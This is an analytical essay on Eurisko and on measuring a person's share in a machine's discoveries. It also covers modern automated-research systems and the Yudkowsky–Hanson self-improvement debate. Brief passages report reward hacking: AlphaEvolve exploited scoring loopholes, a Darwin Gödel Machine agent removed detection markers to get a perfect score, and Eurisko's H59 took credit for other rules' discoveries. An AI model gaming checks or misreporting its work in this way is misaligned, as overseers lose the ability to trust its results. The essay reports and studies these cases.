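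A plain evolutionary search makes random changes to a fleet, keeps the version that wins, and repeats. This is different from the systematic search and random sampling that Lenat thought hopeless. The trends towards smaller ships, more ships and more armour appeared gradually, so an evolutionary search could have followed them without any rule describing them.

However, Lenat had little success with simple methods. Eurisko contained heuristics for generate-and-test, which tries candidates one after another, and for hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements, but he wrote that few such general methods had ever produced a useful result. He was describing all of Eurisko's subjects, not just the fleets. His evolution simulation also improved much faster once earlier successes guided the mutations.

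Eurisko fought about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. A modern computer could run millions, so a plain search that succeeded today might still have been too slow in 1981. The claim that any simulated search would have won therefore needs to hold for a search limited to about 10,000 battles.

Even so, I think a plain search had a fair chance of reaching the 1981 final. Most of Eurisko's battles needed only the 75 main warships, the part of the fleet that gradual improvement explains best. This doesn't explain winning the final, because the opponent there had similar ships and Lenat's advantage was the lifeboat and a plan for using it.

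### What Lenat and Eurisko each added

Lenat judged that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, but he did not report testing either half of that claim. Eurisko couldn't have entered the tournament by itself, since it needed someone to supply the rules and the simulation. That doesn't settle whether it also needed the culling. The runner-up's result shows that a person could reach the final without Eurisko, although Lenat might not have managed it.

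One of Lenat's examples describes a real exchange between him and Eurisko. The rules required some ships to stay back and carry fuel for the rest. Lenat wrote that R7, the heuristic for making two parts of a design the same, "caused us to consider using warships for that purpose". Damaged ships could then change places with fresh ones. The suggestion came from a general heuristic, and people seem to have helped judge its value.

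The simplest explanation for most of the main battle line in 1981 is a new, exploitable set of rules combined with a fast way to test fleets. Eurisko's more distinctive contribution was probably the specialist ships, and Lenat's was recognizing how to use them. The 1982 win makes a better case for learned heuristics, because the old design no longer worked, but the evidence is thinner. Lenat's explanation that he and Eurisko both contributed is consistent with all of this, but it is hard to refute because almost any mixture of the two contributions would fit it.

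### Attempts to rebuild the contest

The LessWrong post *lets reimplement eurisko* proposed rebuilding the program from what Lenat had published. One commenter was baffled that such a successful system had led to almost no further work, and had found no argument that it was a dead end.

Someone later proposed on the same forum trying to design a winning fleet without Eurisko, using standard machine learning and genetic programming. If these ordinary techniques succeeded, the wins would reveal more about the game than about Eurisko. If they failed, that would be some evidence that Eurisko had special abilities. In reply, someone asked how anyone would recognize success, since the tournaments seemed to have ended and there was no obvious archive of the other entries. The proposer suggested checking whether the new fleet resembled Lenat's.

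It would be fairer to test the new design in battles against both Lenat's fleet and a range of conventional ones than to check how closely it resembles Lenat's. A different fleet might be just as good, and fleets can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. One player in *CT Only* thought that large numbers of small fighters and frigates would beat Lenat's kind of fleet at the 1981 level of technology, though another disagreed.

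One player in that thread suggested a plain search that would use random mutation to evolve both the fleets and the choice of which ships to send into battle. Another objected that the search could only be as good as the tactics of its simulated admirals. After about 65 rounds, two fleets of Lenat's main warships would be repairing damage as fast as they inflicted it, so the meson guns on the four Cisors would decide the battle. A simulator that sent the Cisors forward at once would lose them and rate them as worthless. This player thought that evolution might produce the main warship this way, but was unlikely to produce the whole fleet.

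This objection applies to Eurisko too. Either its simulation could use specialist ships sensibly, or something other than battle results kept them in the fleet. Lenat did not explain how his simulation chose targets or held ships back.

Nobody seems to have completed the experiment. One player wrote most of a simulator in Common Lisp, a later version of the language Lenat used. It put every armed ship in the line and picked targets at random, but the player never got it to run a full round of combat. Another had given the job to a team of undergraduates, who found it a little too hard. In *Looking for High Guard Combat Software*, atpollard asked for a program that could resolve fleet battles under these rules, and someone replied that none existed, "except presumably Eurisko".

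### The recovered source code

For decades, Lenat told people who asked that he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. Earlier, in his thesis, he had given the location of AM's four files on a university computer and told readers who wanted to steal the program to take all four. In November 2023, about three months after his death, White_Flame searched for the files by name and found them in SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's old files.

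The AM files had their own area and were easy to identify. White_Flame published them as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. Stanford's library also holds a printout from December 1975, *AM coding in Interlisp*, which could show how the program changed as Lenat developed it. The Eurisko files were mixed with others and took more sorting.

A programmer called seveno4 has got Eurisko running in Medley, a version of Interlisp for modern computers, and White_Flame reported that this took "almost no changes". The public copy of Lenat's code comes with instructions for compiling and starting it, and a setting that controls how much the program prints as it runs. White_Flame has not reported a similar run of AM.

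The Traveller material is less complete. White_Flame found files related to the game, including the draft rule changes from 1982, but did not describe any logs of the overnight runs. The instructions for running Eurisko don't mention Traveller. According to a 2024 post in the Traveller forum thread *eurisko lives*, the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. Eurisko runs, but that does not yet mean anyone can use it to design a fleet.

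If the fleet units do turn up, their creator records would show, even before anyone runs the units, how many of the surviving heuristics Lenat had typed in and how many the program had made. The records would contain much less about the heuristics he deleted, and deleting them took up most of his morning work.

The archives may also contain an outside opinion, in a three-page assessment that Barbara Hayes-Roth wrote in May 1983 with contributions from Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum. It is catalogued as *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* and is one of the few documents about Eurisko from that period that Lenat did not write.

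### A rerun without culling

If researchers had the fleet units, they could start Eurisko from the same twenty large ships and let it run without deleting or rewarding anything. They would need many runs, because the first mutations were random and one success could be luck. If most runs produced a strong fleet within about 10,000 battles, Lenat's culling was not necessary for the 1981 design. To test whether the learned heuristics were necessary, researchers should also run a plain evolutionary search with the same simulator and number of battles.

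A failed rerun would be harder to interpret. Eurisko might have filled up with bad heuristics, as Lenat feared, or it might just have needed more time. Longer runs could distinguish these cases. But even if the program never recovered on its own, someone with no special insight might have rescued it by deleting obvious errors. The rerun would then show only that Eurisko needed a person, who might not have had to be Lenat.

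The starting copy also matters, because a version saved after June 1981 could contain heuristics that had survived Lenat's culling. His judgment would then still be in the program even if nobody touched it again. If parts of the simulation are missing, the people who rewrite them will know which fleet won and could easily favour it without meaning to, for example by programming the simulated admirals to hold the Cisors back.

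No rerun can show what Lenat did each morning. The 1982 win would be even harder to test because the ships and the exact rules are both uncertain.

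## How to measure a person's share in a machine's discovery

A complete rerun of Eurisko could show how often the program won with and without Lenat. It would not confirm or refute his 60/40 split of the credit, because there are several ways to turn those results into shares, and they give different answers.

### Why 60/40 has no fixed meaning

One way to measure a contribution is to remove the contributor and see how much the chance of success falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lenat and Eurisko together had a 50 per cent chance of winning the tournament, Lenat alone had a 10 per cent chance, and Eurisko alone had none. Removing Lenat lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, and removing Eurisko lowers it by 40. These contributions add up to 90 points, more than the original 50, because 40 of the points depended on having both of them and this method counts those 40 twice.

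Another way is to average what each adds over the two orders in which they could join. If Lenat comes first, he brings 10 points and Eurisko adds 40. If Eurisko comes first, it brings nothing and Lenat adds 50. Lenat's average is 30 and Eurisko's is 20, a 60/40 split. But if neither could have won alone, as Lenat said, this method always gives 50/50, however much work each did.

Some philosophers doubt that such shares exist. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that the causes of a single event do not contribute measurable amounts to it, partly because the proposed measures conflict. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire. Oxygen contributed more than the lightning if we measure how necessary each cause was, since a smoker might have started the fire anyway but nothing burns without oxygen. The lightning contributed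 more if we measure how close each cause came to being enough on its own. Typing in the Traveller rulebook was like supplying the oxygen. Eurisko could not have won without the rules, but the other entrants had them too.

*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) defends degrees of causation, arguing that people think about causes this way and that it helps scientists decide which causes deserve attention. Baron and colleagues reply that people who give a middling answer about whether one thing caused another may just be unsure, citing an experiment in which such answers came with low confidence. Whoever is right, a percentage share still needs a stated measure, and Lenat didn't give one.

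Baron and colleagues still allow two better questions. They find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, as when smoking causes more heart disease in a population than obesity does. For Eurisko, we could ask how much Lenat's culling raises its chance of winning over many runs. They also accept that one polluter can cause more of a lake's pollution than another, because pollution comes in amounts. We could likewise count how many design rules came from Lenat and how many from Eurisko, but a tournament win doesn't come in amounts.

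One can also record separately who generated the ideas and who selected them, instead of using a single scale. This can conflict with credit by removal. A program might propose every winning idea and still be replaceable by another source of random proposals, while the person who chose among them was indispensable.

In *Computational Creativity* (2012), Colton and Wiggins describe research on creative programs as a gradual transfer of responsibilities from people to software. In one of their examples, a painting program evolved pictures of city skylines, at first using a scoring formula written by a person. A second program, HR, then invented ten new formulas from the concepts in the original. One gave higher scores to pictures with more buildings in the centre, so the painting program stacked buildings on top of each other. Software had taken over part of the selection, but a person had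 still supplied the concepts for the formulas.

### How selection changes a hit rate

Suppose a program writes 1,000 rules, and 50 of them (5 per cent) are good. A reviewer keeps 90 per cent of the good rules and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 45 good rules and 95 bad ones, so about 32 per cent of the kept rules are good. If a second, equally accurate reviewer independently judges those 140 rules, an average of 40.5 good rules and 9.5 bad ones remain, so 81 per cent are good.

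The calculation is easier with odds. The program starts with 1 good rule for every 19 bad ones. Each review multiplies those odds by 90/10, or 9, so they are 9 to 19 after one review and 81 to 19 after two. If a reviewer keeps a fraction *g* of the good rules and *b* of the bad ones, *n* independent reviews multiply the odds by (*g*/*b*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The program has not improved. Anyone who saw only the 50 rules left at the end would think it was right 80 per cent of the time, when it is right only 5 per cent of the time. Lenat's 1981 experiment started from a lower rate, with two potentially useful heuristics among 298. The same reviewer would need three independent passes to make that output look about as good, raising the share of potentially useful heuristics to 6, 35 and then 83 per cent.

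Real reviewers can be much less accurate. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers the first had accepted, and 96 of the 558 it had rejected. If the first committee's decisions define a good paper, acceptance by the second multiplied the odds that a paper was good by only about 2.8. Selecting papers by one such review would raise a hit rate of 5 per cent to about 13 per cent.

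But a weak filter can have a large effect if someone applies it every day. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rules are good, and each morning a reviewer deletes 10 per cent of the remaining bad rules and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the remaining good ones. After 30 mornings, roughly the number Lenat may have had before the first tournament, about 37 good rules and 40 bad ones would remain. The share of good rules would have risen from 5 to 48 per cent.

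This assumes that the reviewer makes different mistakes each time. Someone who always overlooks the same flaw won't catch it by looking again. Lenat's successive judgments were probably partly independent, because each overnight run gave him new evidence about how the surviving heuristics behaved.

### When the kept rules write the next ones

Culling also affected which of Eurisko's heuristics produced the next ones. Suppose that 24 per cent of the heuristics produced by good heuristics are good, compared with 4 per cent of those produced by bad ones. If every heuristic produces the same number of new ones and nobody reviews them, a program that starts with 5 per cent good heuristics stays at 5 per cent, since 0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.

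Suppose the first reviewer, who keeps 90 per cent of good rules and 10 per cent of bad ones, checks each batch once. The program then uses only the surviving rules to generate the next batch.

| Batch | Share good before review | Share good after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% |
| 4 | 16% | 63% |

The figures level off at about 17 per cent before review and 65 per cent after it. The rise before review is misleading because nobody has yet touched those rules, so the program would appear to have more than tripled its own hit rate. Records of what created each rule would not correct this impression, since they would correctly list another rule as the creator rather than the reviewer. Eurisko's creator records have the same limitation.

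The improvement would disappear if the reviewer stopped culling. About 7 per cent of the next batch would be good, and about 5.5 per cent of the one after that. A program that could do some of the selecting itself would keep more of the gain. Stopping the culling partway through a run and checking the new heuristics would therefore help show how much of the selecting the program does, even without a full rerun.

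### Tests that separate the person from the program

The table lists six ways to separate a person's contribution from a program's, and how far Lenat's published work went with each.

| Test | AM | Eurisko |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without human selection | Lenat reported unguided runs | Possible, but he reported no fleet design without culling |
| Selection by chance | Possible for the examples he chose to publish; none reported | Possible with a second copy of the program; none reported |
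| A judge who doesn't know the source | Possible by mixing AM's concepts with a person's; none reported | The game's rules decided battles regardless of who designed the fleet; no such check on heuristics |
| A complete count of outputs | Totals reported, but they differ between accounts | Done for the batch of 298 heuristics, but not for the rules he culled |
| A log of every intervention | One unedited trace, but no full record of changes between runs | Creator records, but no published list of deletions |
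| A criterion fixed in advance | None for the value of a concept | Winning the tournament; no equivalent for most other subjects |

Selection by chance is the least obvious of these. Deleting heuristics might have helped Eurisko because it then had fewer to run, in which case Lenat's taste would not have mattered. He could have tested this with three copies of the program, choosing which heuristics to delete from one, deleting the same number at random from another, and leaving the third alone. If the random deletions had worked as well as his, the benefit would have come from having fewer rules. In the earlier example, a reviewer who kept 140 of the 1,000 rules at random would save about 7 good ones instead of 45. The main obstacle to such a test in 1981 would have been computer time.

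A different comparison keeps the generator the same and changes the selector. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) did this with research ideas written by an AI system. An automatic ranker chose one set and a human expert chose another. Only 17 of the expert's 49 choices were also among the ranker's top ideas, so changing the selector replaced about two-thirds of the ideas a reader would see.

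If no criterion is fixed in advance, the same judgment can both select the results and evaluate them. A reviewer who keeps the rules that look good, then counts how many of the kept rules look good, will get a figure close to 100 per cent. The tournament provided a fixed criterion for judging Eurisko's fleets, but not its heuristics.

The easiest method is to count outputs. Colton and Wiggins use the term "curation coefficient" for how selectively a program's author has chosen from its output. *Weird AI Yankovic* (2020), about a program that writes parody song lyrics, defines it as the number of runs needed before a person is comfortable sharing a result. The program's author needed 31 runs to get 15 lyrics worth posting, or about two runs for each. The author admitted that this selection might be biased and published all 31 results so that readers could judge for themselves.

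A count of rejected ideas is less useful if it mixes different kinds of rejection. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a program that generated about ten ideas for improving on each of several published papers, with the aim of finding one that worked. People rejected some of the ideas, and others failed to beat the existing method in experiments. A success rate of one in ten doesn't show how much of the selection people did. The same report cites another project's count of 21 real innovations among about 5,000 ideas.

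### The AI Scientist's submitted papers

The AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators, uses language models to propose an idea in machine learning, run the experiments and write the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues reported in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) that one of the system's papers had scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and this one accepted about 70 per cent of submissions.

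The researchers chose three ideas from about 40 that the program had generated around the workshop's theme. The program then worked through each idea several times from different random starting points, and the researchers picked the best manuscript for each. They wanted to know whether the program could produce at least one paper that would survive peer review, not how often it would.

Yamada and colleagues give fuller counts in their 2026 paper, listing 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 finished write-ups, from which they chose the three submissions. The accepted paper came from a group of 24 write-ups, and the other two from groups of seven and six. The number of ideas is about four times the earlier figure. The reasons given for choosing manuscripts also differ. The first account mentions overall coherence and scientific quality, while the second lists fit with the workshop,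 working code and correct formatting. A log made at the time would have settled how many ideas there were and why these manuscripts were chosen.

The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave the accepted paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in the top 45 per cent. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The researchers withdrew the accepted paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

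Yamada and colleagues argue that their filtering mainly saved money, because without it the program would have produced the same papers along with many worse ones. This fairly defends the claim that the program wrote the paper, since nobody edited the text or the code. It doesn't apply to the success rate of one acceptance in three, which covers only manuscripts that people had already chosen. No outside reviewer saw the other 34. People also guided what the program worked on. For the applied paper, they changed its instructions to favour real-world subjects and picked an idea that suited a dataset on crop pests.

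Lenat could not have used the same defence for Eurisko, because a run without culling would have produced different heuristics, not the same ones plus some worse ones.

Blind review also has limits. The accepted paper tested a method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it didn't work. When the researchers checked the code themselves, they found that about 57 per cent of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. The reviewers could judge the paper without bias against AI, but they couldn't have learned about the overlap from the text.

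### Agents working on unpublished questions

A developer could submit dozens of generated papers for blind review and report only the acceptances. To avoid this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

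Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further computing power for experiments, and full web access.

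The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with reasonable hypotheses, then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

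The researchers documented that they fixed a software fault, gave the agents an extra day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions supplied a research idea. They had also revised the agents' general instructions after earlier trial runs, which is closer to how Lenat reworked his programs between runs. The failure is more convincing because all this help could only have improved the papers. If the papers had succeeded, readers would have had to ask how much the extra day and the rewrite contributed.

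This design has almost the opposite weakness to the workshop experiment. Nobody picked the best of many manuscripts, but the judges knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Two papers are also a small sample. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found most of the same problems. They planned further tests with newer models.

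Some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly, so they asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would receive at least a weak acceptance. Most respondents wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Recording such predictions makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was obvious.

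The agents could also get reviews from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they had no good papers to test this on. They therefore couldn't tell whether the reviewer would accept any good papers, as it would have to do to be useful for selection.

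## What this implies for claims of autonomous self-improvement

The hope that a program might keep improving itself is older than AM. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes two statements of it from the 1960s. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement".

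Eurisko wrote heuristics and used some of them to write others. Whether it had the capacity for self-improvement that Minsky meant depends on how much of the work Lenat did each morning.

### The argument from the source of judgment

The case against calling Eurisko a self-improving program has three steps:

1. A system can improve itself only if something separates better modifications from worse ones.
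2. If a person does the separating, the system that improves itself is the program together with the person.
3. The speed of improvement, and how far it can go, then depend partly on the person.

It's hard to deny that something must separate good changes from bad, but it doesn't have to be a judge. Animals adapt to their surroundings without anyone comparing them, because some survive and breed and others don't. A program could even improve itself without testing changes by trial. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected score. Such proofs are so hard to find that nobody has built a practical version. Even in this design, a person defines the score at the start.

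Whether the improving system includes the person depends on whether "improving" means making lasting gains or being able to continue making them without help. A pupil whose teacher marks every essay still becomes a better writer and keeps the skill after she leaves school, but she may not go on improving without a teacher. Eurisko kept some of its gains, since its general heuristics from 1981 still applied in 1982. But Lenat published no long run without culling, so we don't know whether it could have gone on improving alone. Johnson wrote in 1984 that Eurisko had designed its fleet using principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". That is a fair description of the fleet, but it doesn't tell us whether Eurisko could have found the next set of principles without help.

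Lenat's reviews limited how much a faster computer could have sped up Eurisko, which ran for about 12 hours between reviews. If each review took him an hour, a computer 100 times faster would have cut the run to about seven minutes, but the full cycle would have shrunk only from 13 hours to 67 minutes, which is about 12 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast computer, each cycle would have taken an hour. Lenat could have reduced the delay by reviewing less often, but bad heuristics would then have had longer to produce more bad heuristics.

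The limit on what a program and a person can discover together is looser than it sounds, because people can recognize good ideas they would never have had. Lenat's group found the cross-shaped chip device extremely unintuitive, but Gibbons could build one and see that it worked. The limit depends on how well the person can check an idea. Lenat could check a fleet by simulating a battle, but he rewarded only heuristics he understood, so his understanding probably limited Eurisko's heuristics more than its ships.

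### Setting a goal and judging each result

One objection is that every program gets its goal from somebody. If supplying the goal made that person part of the system, no program could count as improving itself. People would hardly count either, since evolution gave them many of their goals.

This objection works against anyone who demands a program with no human influence. But a person who sets a criterion and then leaves contributes much less than one who judges every result. Each yes-or-no choice can halve the number of candidates, so 20 choices can pick out one design from about a million. Someone who judges repeatedly can therefore steer a program to a particular answer without writing it down, and perhaps without noticing. A fixed criterion such as "win the battle" leaves less room for this because it applies the same test to every fleet.

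A criterion can also contain the answer from the start. If Lenat had scored fleets by their resemblance to a known winner, the design would have been entirely his, even if he never intervened during the run. So a person's contribution depends on what they knew when they wrote the criterion, as well as on how often they intervened. Someone who rewrites the criterion whenever the results look wrong is again judging the results.

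### Replacing the person's judgment with software

Perhaps a program could have learned to do whatever Lenat did each morning. Eurisko already kept simple models of its users and used these models to help choose what to work on. If a new user typed a certain keyboard command while the program was starting up, it classed the person as probably impatient and used to other computer systems. Eurisko also recorded the creators of its units. If it had recorded deletions in a similar way, it could have searched for patterns in Lenat's taste. Lenat did not report trying this, and wrote that little work had gone into modelling users.

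Developers of today's language models do something similar on a large scale. They have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions to train the first. Each human judgment can then influence training on many more answers. However, the second model can reproduce people's mistakes and add new ones, and heavy training against its predictions produces answers that score well because of those mistakes. Developers then need new human judgments, or some other signal, to correct the second model.

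AI researchers are automating other kinds of checking too, increasingly having AI systems write tests and check code as well as write it, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). If software could do all the judging, people would no longer limit the speed of improvement. The software's judgment would still come partly from the people it had learned from, but a student's judgment also comes partly from her teachers.

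Lenat thought a program could be worth building even if it didn't work alone. He expected Eurisko to act "less as a pupil, more as a co-researcher" as it matured. He also gave it the initiative in conversations, on the principle that "the user can request but never demand". Eurisko treated a request as a high-priority task, but it could do another task first if it rated that one higher. Lenat had noticed that AI researchers enjoyed seeing a program keep control and mathematicians didn't, so Eurisko simulated being "quite subservient" when it worked with mathematicians.

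If the natural way to use such a program is in partnership with a person, its performance alone may be the wrong thing to measure. This is a good defence of Eurisko as a research tool, but it does not support the stronger claim that Eurisko improved itself, because on this view the improvement was in how Lenat and the program worked together.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Eurisko

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, did more than anyone to make Eurisko an example in arguments about self-improvement. He called it the "current record holder in seed AI", meaning AI built to improve itself, in a mailing-list message titled *EURISKO article obtained* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Until he obtained that article, he had known Eurisko only from secondhand accounts. The article was *The Nature of Heuristics*, not the later paper in which Lenat divided the credit 60/40.

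In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. A guide to the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also lists a second debate, held live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's view as an expectation of gradual change, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades.

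In his post *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He was impressed that it could rewrite even the heuristics that rewrote other heuristics, which in his view made it more recursive than human beings or natural selection. But he wrote that it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

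Yudkowsky used Eurisko to argue that a program needs more than access to its own code to take off. He did not present it as a program that had nearly done so. Lenat's culling strengthens his argument, because Eurisko stalled even with a person supplying some of the judgment it lacked. A reader asked Yudkowsky why a program written a quarter of a century earlier should still hold the record. The question was reasonable, because a promising method would normally have attracted successors.

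Yudkowsky argued more generally that a tiny difference in ability could make an enormous difference to the outcome of self-improvement, because it could change how many further improvements each improvement leads to. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, one improvement produces a total of about 1,700 before progress stops, but at an average of 1.0006 progress can continue indefinitely.

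By the same arithmetic, if Lenat's culling raised the average from 0.9 to 1.1, then without him each improvement would have led to about ten in total before progress ended. If he raised it from 1.1 to 1.2, Eurisko would have kept improving without him, but more slowly. Nobody measured these averages, and they could change as the program ran out of easy improvements. For Eurisko's control code, where its changes always caused bugs, the average was probably close to zero.

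Hanson doubted that an AI's access to its own workings made it so different from earlier technology, since people already use computers to design better computers. When Yudkowsky suggested that such tools made people only slightly more productive, Hanson asked whether he really believed this, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" On this view, Lenat and Eurisko were another example of people and machines improving each other.

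In reply to this kind of comparison, Yudkowsky wrote, "Recursion that can rewrite the cognitive level is worth distinguishing." Better tools don't change the human brain, but a program that redesigns its own thinking also changes what will make the next redesign. One reader asked whether modifying the genes that build the brain would also count, but with a longer cycle. Eurisko falls between these cases. It could change its heuristics, but Lenat did part of the thinking that selected them, and neither he nor the program could rewrite how he thought.

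In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Hanson wrote that anyone who thought AI far more likely than past inventions to let one group win everything needed "a damn good additional argument". Eurisko could not provide one. It stalled even with human help, so it is not evidence that a later program would improve itself rapidly without such help, though it doesn't rule this out for a far more capable program.

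### Lenat's turn to Cyc

Lenat responded to Eurisko's limits by starting Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing it down. He started it in 1984, when he moved to a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He and his colleagues typed in facts and rules too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things after they die.

In the 1987 paper with Feigenbaum, Lenat argued that a program learns at the edges of what it already knows. AM and Eurisko started with little knowledge and soon exhausted what they could reach from it. He planned to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn mostly by reading. If this had worked, people would have supplied a huge amount of judgment at first and less over time.

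In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether Cyc was a sensible response to Eurisko's stalling. Yudkowsky wrote in *Recursion, Magic* that Lenat had gone on to "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson answered in *I Heart CYC* that he found Lenat's theory of why Eurisko stalled quite plausible, and that Yudkowsky had not explained what was wrong with it. Both accepted that Eurisko was missing something. Yudkowsky thought it was a better way of thinking, and Hanson thought it could be a large stock of ordinary knowledge.

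Cyc's later history doesn't settle whether a program with broad knowledge can also do the judging. Lenat's company, Cycorp, made a profit by building custom systems for clients, but people were still adding knowledge to Cyc decades later, and it never took over that work. Today's language models are a better test because they absorbed far more of the world's knowledge by training on text, without anyone entering it fact by fact.

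### Programs that score changes by running code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much like Eurisko's fleet design, with a language model in place of the mutation operators. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of the same name. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that returns a score. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier versions from its database, with their scores, and prompts it for changes. AlphaEvolve then runs the new version, stores it with its score, and repeats the process.

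With this loop, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. Its scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

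AlphaEvolve also contributed in a small way to its own successor. It sped up one component used in training Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve relies on, by an average of 23 per cent. The component was a small part of the work, so total training time fell by only 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of this self-improvement took months.

Lenat had to weed Eurisko's ideas each morning. Nobody had to do this for AlphaEvolve, so its developers can claim more autonomy for it than Lenat could for Eurisko. But people chose AlphaEvolve's problems, wrote the scoring programs and supplied the starting code. The mathematician Terence Tao was one of two outside experts who suggested most of the mathematical problems and advised on how to present them.

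People also had to revise the scoring. Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. It sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, if a scoring program was meant to check that a function is positive everywhere but tested only a finite set of points, AlphaEvolve could find a function that was positive at those points and negative between them. People had to notice such cases and write stricter tests, much as Lenat's group had to notice that Eurisko's flip-flop depended on a bug.

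The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to what Lenat wanted, because its agents modify their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of that name, replacing the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. It began with a single coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model read the records of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the agent then edited its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score on a set of programming tasks.

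After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. They improved less when the researchers did not let the agent that wrote the modifications change, which suggests that the improvements helped to produce further improvements.

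People still chose the tests, the rule for picking parents and the underlying language model, none of which the agents could change. The agents relied on the model for much of their reasoning, so its ability limited how much the agents could improve. Training the model also took people a great deal of work. But the scores came from running code, and no person chose which agent to develop next.

The researchers also found a case much like H59, the heuristic that put its name on other rules' discoveries. They had asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such reports. People discovered this by reading what the agent had done.

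Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether human ideas still help when a program can measure its own success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise its scores on safety tests without losing general ability. The researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

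The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The winning methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on larger models. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve the results. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that a person must keep supplying judgment. But it applies only to problems that somebody has already turned into a reliable score, and Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them existed.

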